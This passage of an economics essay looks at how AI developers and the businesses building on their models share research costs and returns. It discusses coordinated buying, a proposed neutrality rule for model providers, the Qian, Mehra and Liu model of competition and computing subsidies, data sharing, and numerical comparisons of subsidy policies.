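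They don't think the buyer has to be a government. The Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, and IBM contributed directly to fundamental advances in microelectronics. In the nineteenth century, railways needed better steel for their rails, and both railways and steamships needed materials that could contain steam. Other industries then used the improved materials. These buyers all wanted something at the limit of what was possible, could pay for it, and happened to need improvements that were useful elsewhere.

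The software industry is the closest equivalent among today's AI customers, since it pays for better coding agents and adopts them quickly. But software companies mostly buy access to models that already exist, and many switch within weeks when a better one comes out. These purchases reward a developer after it succeeds, whereas a promise to buy a chip that nobody could yet make also protected the manufacturer against the risk that its research would be hard to sell.

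Large technology companies share more of the risk. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Some also use AI heavily in their own products, as the Bell System and IBM used electronics. But several also sell developers computing power, so part of the money comes back to them. These deals can also restrict the developer. For several years, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider.

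Smaller adopters could try to act as one large buyer. In the earlier example of legal test cases, a set costing 50 would be worth 2 to each of 100 law firms. Suppose each firm promises to pay 0.6, but only if at least 90 firms sign. If exactly 90 do, they raise 54, which covers the cost, and each gains 1.4. A firm that is sure the others will sign still has a reason to stay out, because it will get the better model anyway. Professional associations may be able to overcome this, since they already collect fees from most of a sector.

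### Should model providers have to treat customers alike?

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule in response to disputes in which developers cut off application builders. The rule would forbid providers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, access, speed or quality of service, and would count a provider's own applications as customers. Providers could still charge more for faster service and refuse service for reasons such as security. They couldn't charge customers for switching or give affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce.

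Congress could pass such a rule, the Federal Trade Commission could try to issue one, courts could impose it in antitrust cases, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a law, because a regulation would face legal challenges, lawsuits would deal with one company at a time, and companies have little reason to restrain themselves. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, which already bans similar conduct by large online platforms, to generative AI services.

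The benefit would come mainly from products that builders now consider too risky. In the earlier example, a builder gave up on a product costing 100 because its supplier had a 25% chance of withdrawing. If a rule cut that chance to 10%, the expected return would rise from 97.5 to 117, and the builder would go ahead.

But neutrality could also hinder coordination. The draft law covers differences in which model versions a customer can use, and it applies to partners and affiliates. If OpenAI let its deployment company work with an unreleased model, a competing consultancy might call that an undue preference, even though early access would improve foresight. A better rule might allow early access on published terms that any comparable partner could meet.

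The draft also has no size threshold, so it would bind a new developer with few customers as well as the market leaders. Starting with the largest providers would probably make more sense, since a builder can easily do without a small one.

### Competition policy and computing subsidies

Governments could also try to make application builders compete harder or help to pay for their computing. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyse these policies with a model of one developer and two rival firms, such as two sellers of AI legal assistants. Firm $i$ prepares $V_i$ units of its own data and pays the developer to fine-tune the model on them. Its product then has quality $q_i = \alpha + V_i$, where $\alpha$ is the quality of the developer's general model. Demand for the product is

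$$d_i = (1 + q_i - p_i) + \theta_q(q_i - q_j) + \theta_p(p_j - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, the subscript $j$ marks its rival, and $\theta_p$ and $\theta_q$ measure how readily customers move to the cheaper or the better product. Fine-tuning costs the developer $c_F V_i^2$ in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm $c_V V_i^2$. The developer first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for each later request. The firms then choose how much data to use and finally set their own prices.

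A rule against hidden fees would raise $\theta_p$, and a rule against exaggerated claims or fake reviews would raise $\theta_q$. A subsidy would cover part of the developer's computing cost. Some Chinese cities already offer such subsidies. Beijing covers up to 30% of the cost, and Shenzhen covers up to 50%.

| Policy | Consumers | Developer's profit | The two firms' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain only if $c_F + 2c_V$ is high enough | Falls if quality competition is strong, otherwise rises | May rise or fall |
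| More quality competition | Always gain | Rises | Fall |
| Computing subsidy | Always gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if $c_F + 2c_V$ is low enough and the subsidy isn't too large | Rises | Fall if $c_F$ is high, otherwise rise |

(One passage of policy advice in the paper reverses the two conditions on $c_F + 2c_V$. The table follows the formal results.)

More price competition can leave consumers worse off. A firm that earns less from each customer has less reason to improve its product, so it fine-tunes on less data. The developer responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which partly offsets this reduction. When computing and data are cheap, the fall in quality hurts consumers more than the lower prices help them.

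As computing gets cheaper, policies that promote price competition may stop working, while subsidies may become worthwhile. This is because a subsidy is worthwhile only when firms can respond by fine-tuning much more.

The model is most useful as a warning that a policy aimed at one side changes what the other side does. It leaves out much of the theory of general-purpose technologies. The quality of the general model, $\alpha$, is fixed, so the developer never responds to adopters' inventions by improving it. The paper's model has only one application sector, so there is no horizontal externality. The test for subsidies also ignores profits, so a subsidy could fail the test and still increase total surplus. A government would need to know the cost thresholds before choosing between the policies, but Qian and colleagues don't estimate them for any real market.

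### Sharing data and paying for experiments

The cost of preparing data counts twice as much as the cost of computing in these conditions, which is a reason to consider data policy too. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI legal assistant, spent 4,000 hours of lawyers' and engineers' time preparing 30,000 legal questions, or about eight minutes a question. If a public body prepared a set like this once, rival companies wouldn't each have to pay for it. Developers could also use it to find where their models fail on legal questions.

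Shared data would therefore reduce both externalities, but some data is hard to share. Privacy rules limit what hospitals can release, and a company whose data gives it an advantage won't want to share it with competitors. Public test cases seem easier to arrange than pooled business records, because a test set can be useful without being very large.

Adopters may also worry that a developer will use their data to build a competing product. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law would forbid a provider from using an application's nonpublic business information to compete with that application. The ban might make companies more willing to work closely with developers, although outsiders would struggle to detect violations.

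Governments could also help pay for training and trials of new procedures. The case is strongest where others can learn from the results, because a hospital deciding whether to spend a year finding out which changes work will ignore the benefit to other hospitals. A grant could require the hospital to publish what it learned, including what failed. The history of business computing suggests giving priority to organisations with complicated procedures, such as insurers and hospitals, which otherwise tend to move last and have few examples to follow.

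Deciding what to subsidise would be hard because co-invention looks much like ordinary management. Companies could therefore relabel routine training and meetings to claim the money. Grants for specific trials are easier to check than a general tax credit.

### Why it matters how developers get paid

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warned against judging a policy that raises developers' returns without considering its effect on adopters. The numerical example shows why the source of the money matters. The table compares two subsidies with a policy, such as protection from competition, that lets the developer take 60% of the value instead of 50%. Total surplus is net of all research costs, whoever pays them.

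| Policy | $z$ | $T$ | Total surplus | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.418 | 0 |
| Pay half of the developer's research costs | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.449 | 0.020 |
| Pay half of the adopters' research costs | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.612 | 0.327 |
| Raise the developer's share to 60% | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.354 | 0 |

Either subsidy leads both sides to invent more. The larger share costs the government nothing, but adopters cut their own research so much that even the developer's technology gets slightly worse.

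The subsidy to adopters raises total surplus more mainly because it is much larger. If the government spent only 0.020 on it, total surplus would rise by 0.039, compared with 0.031 for the subsidy to the developer. That difference is small, and different costs could easily reverse it. Raising the developer's share can also help if it starts very low. In this example, raising it from 5% to 15% would increase total surplus slightly.

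Restricting Chinese open models would probably work partly like the arrangement in the last row of the table. American developers would face less competition, could charge more and would have more money for research, while companies that built on the cheaper models would keep less of the value of their work. There may be good security reasons to accept that loss. But anyone who claims that the restriction would also speed up American innovation would have to show that the developers' extra research was worth more than the inventions adopters gave up.
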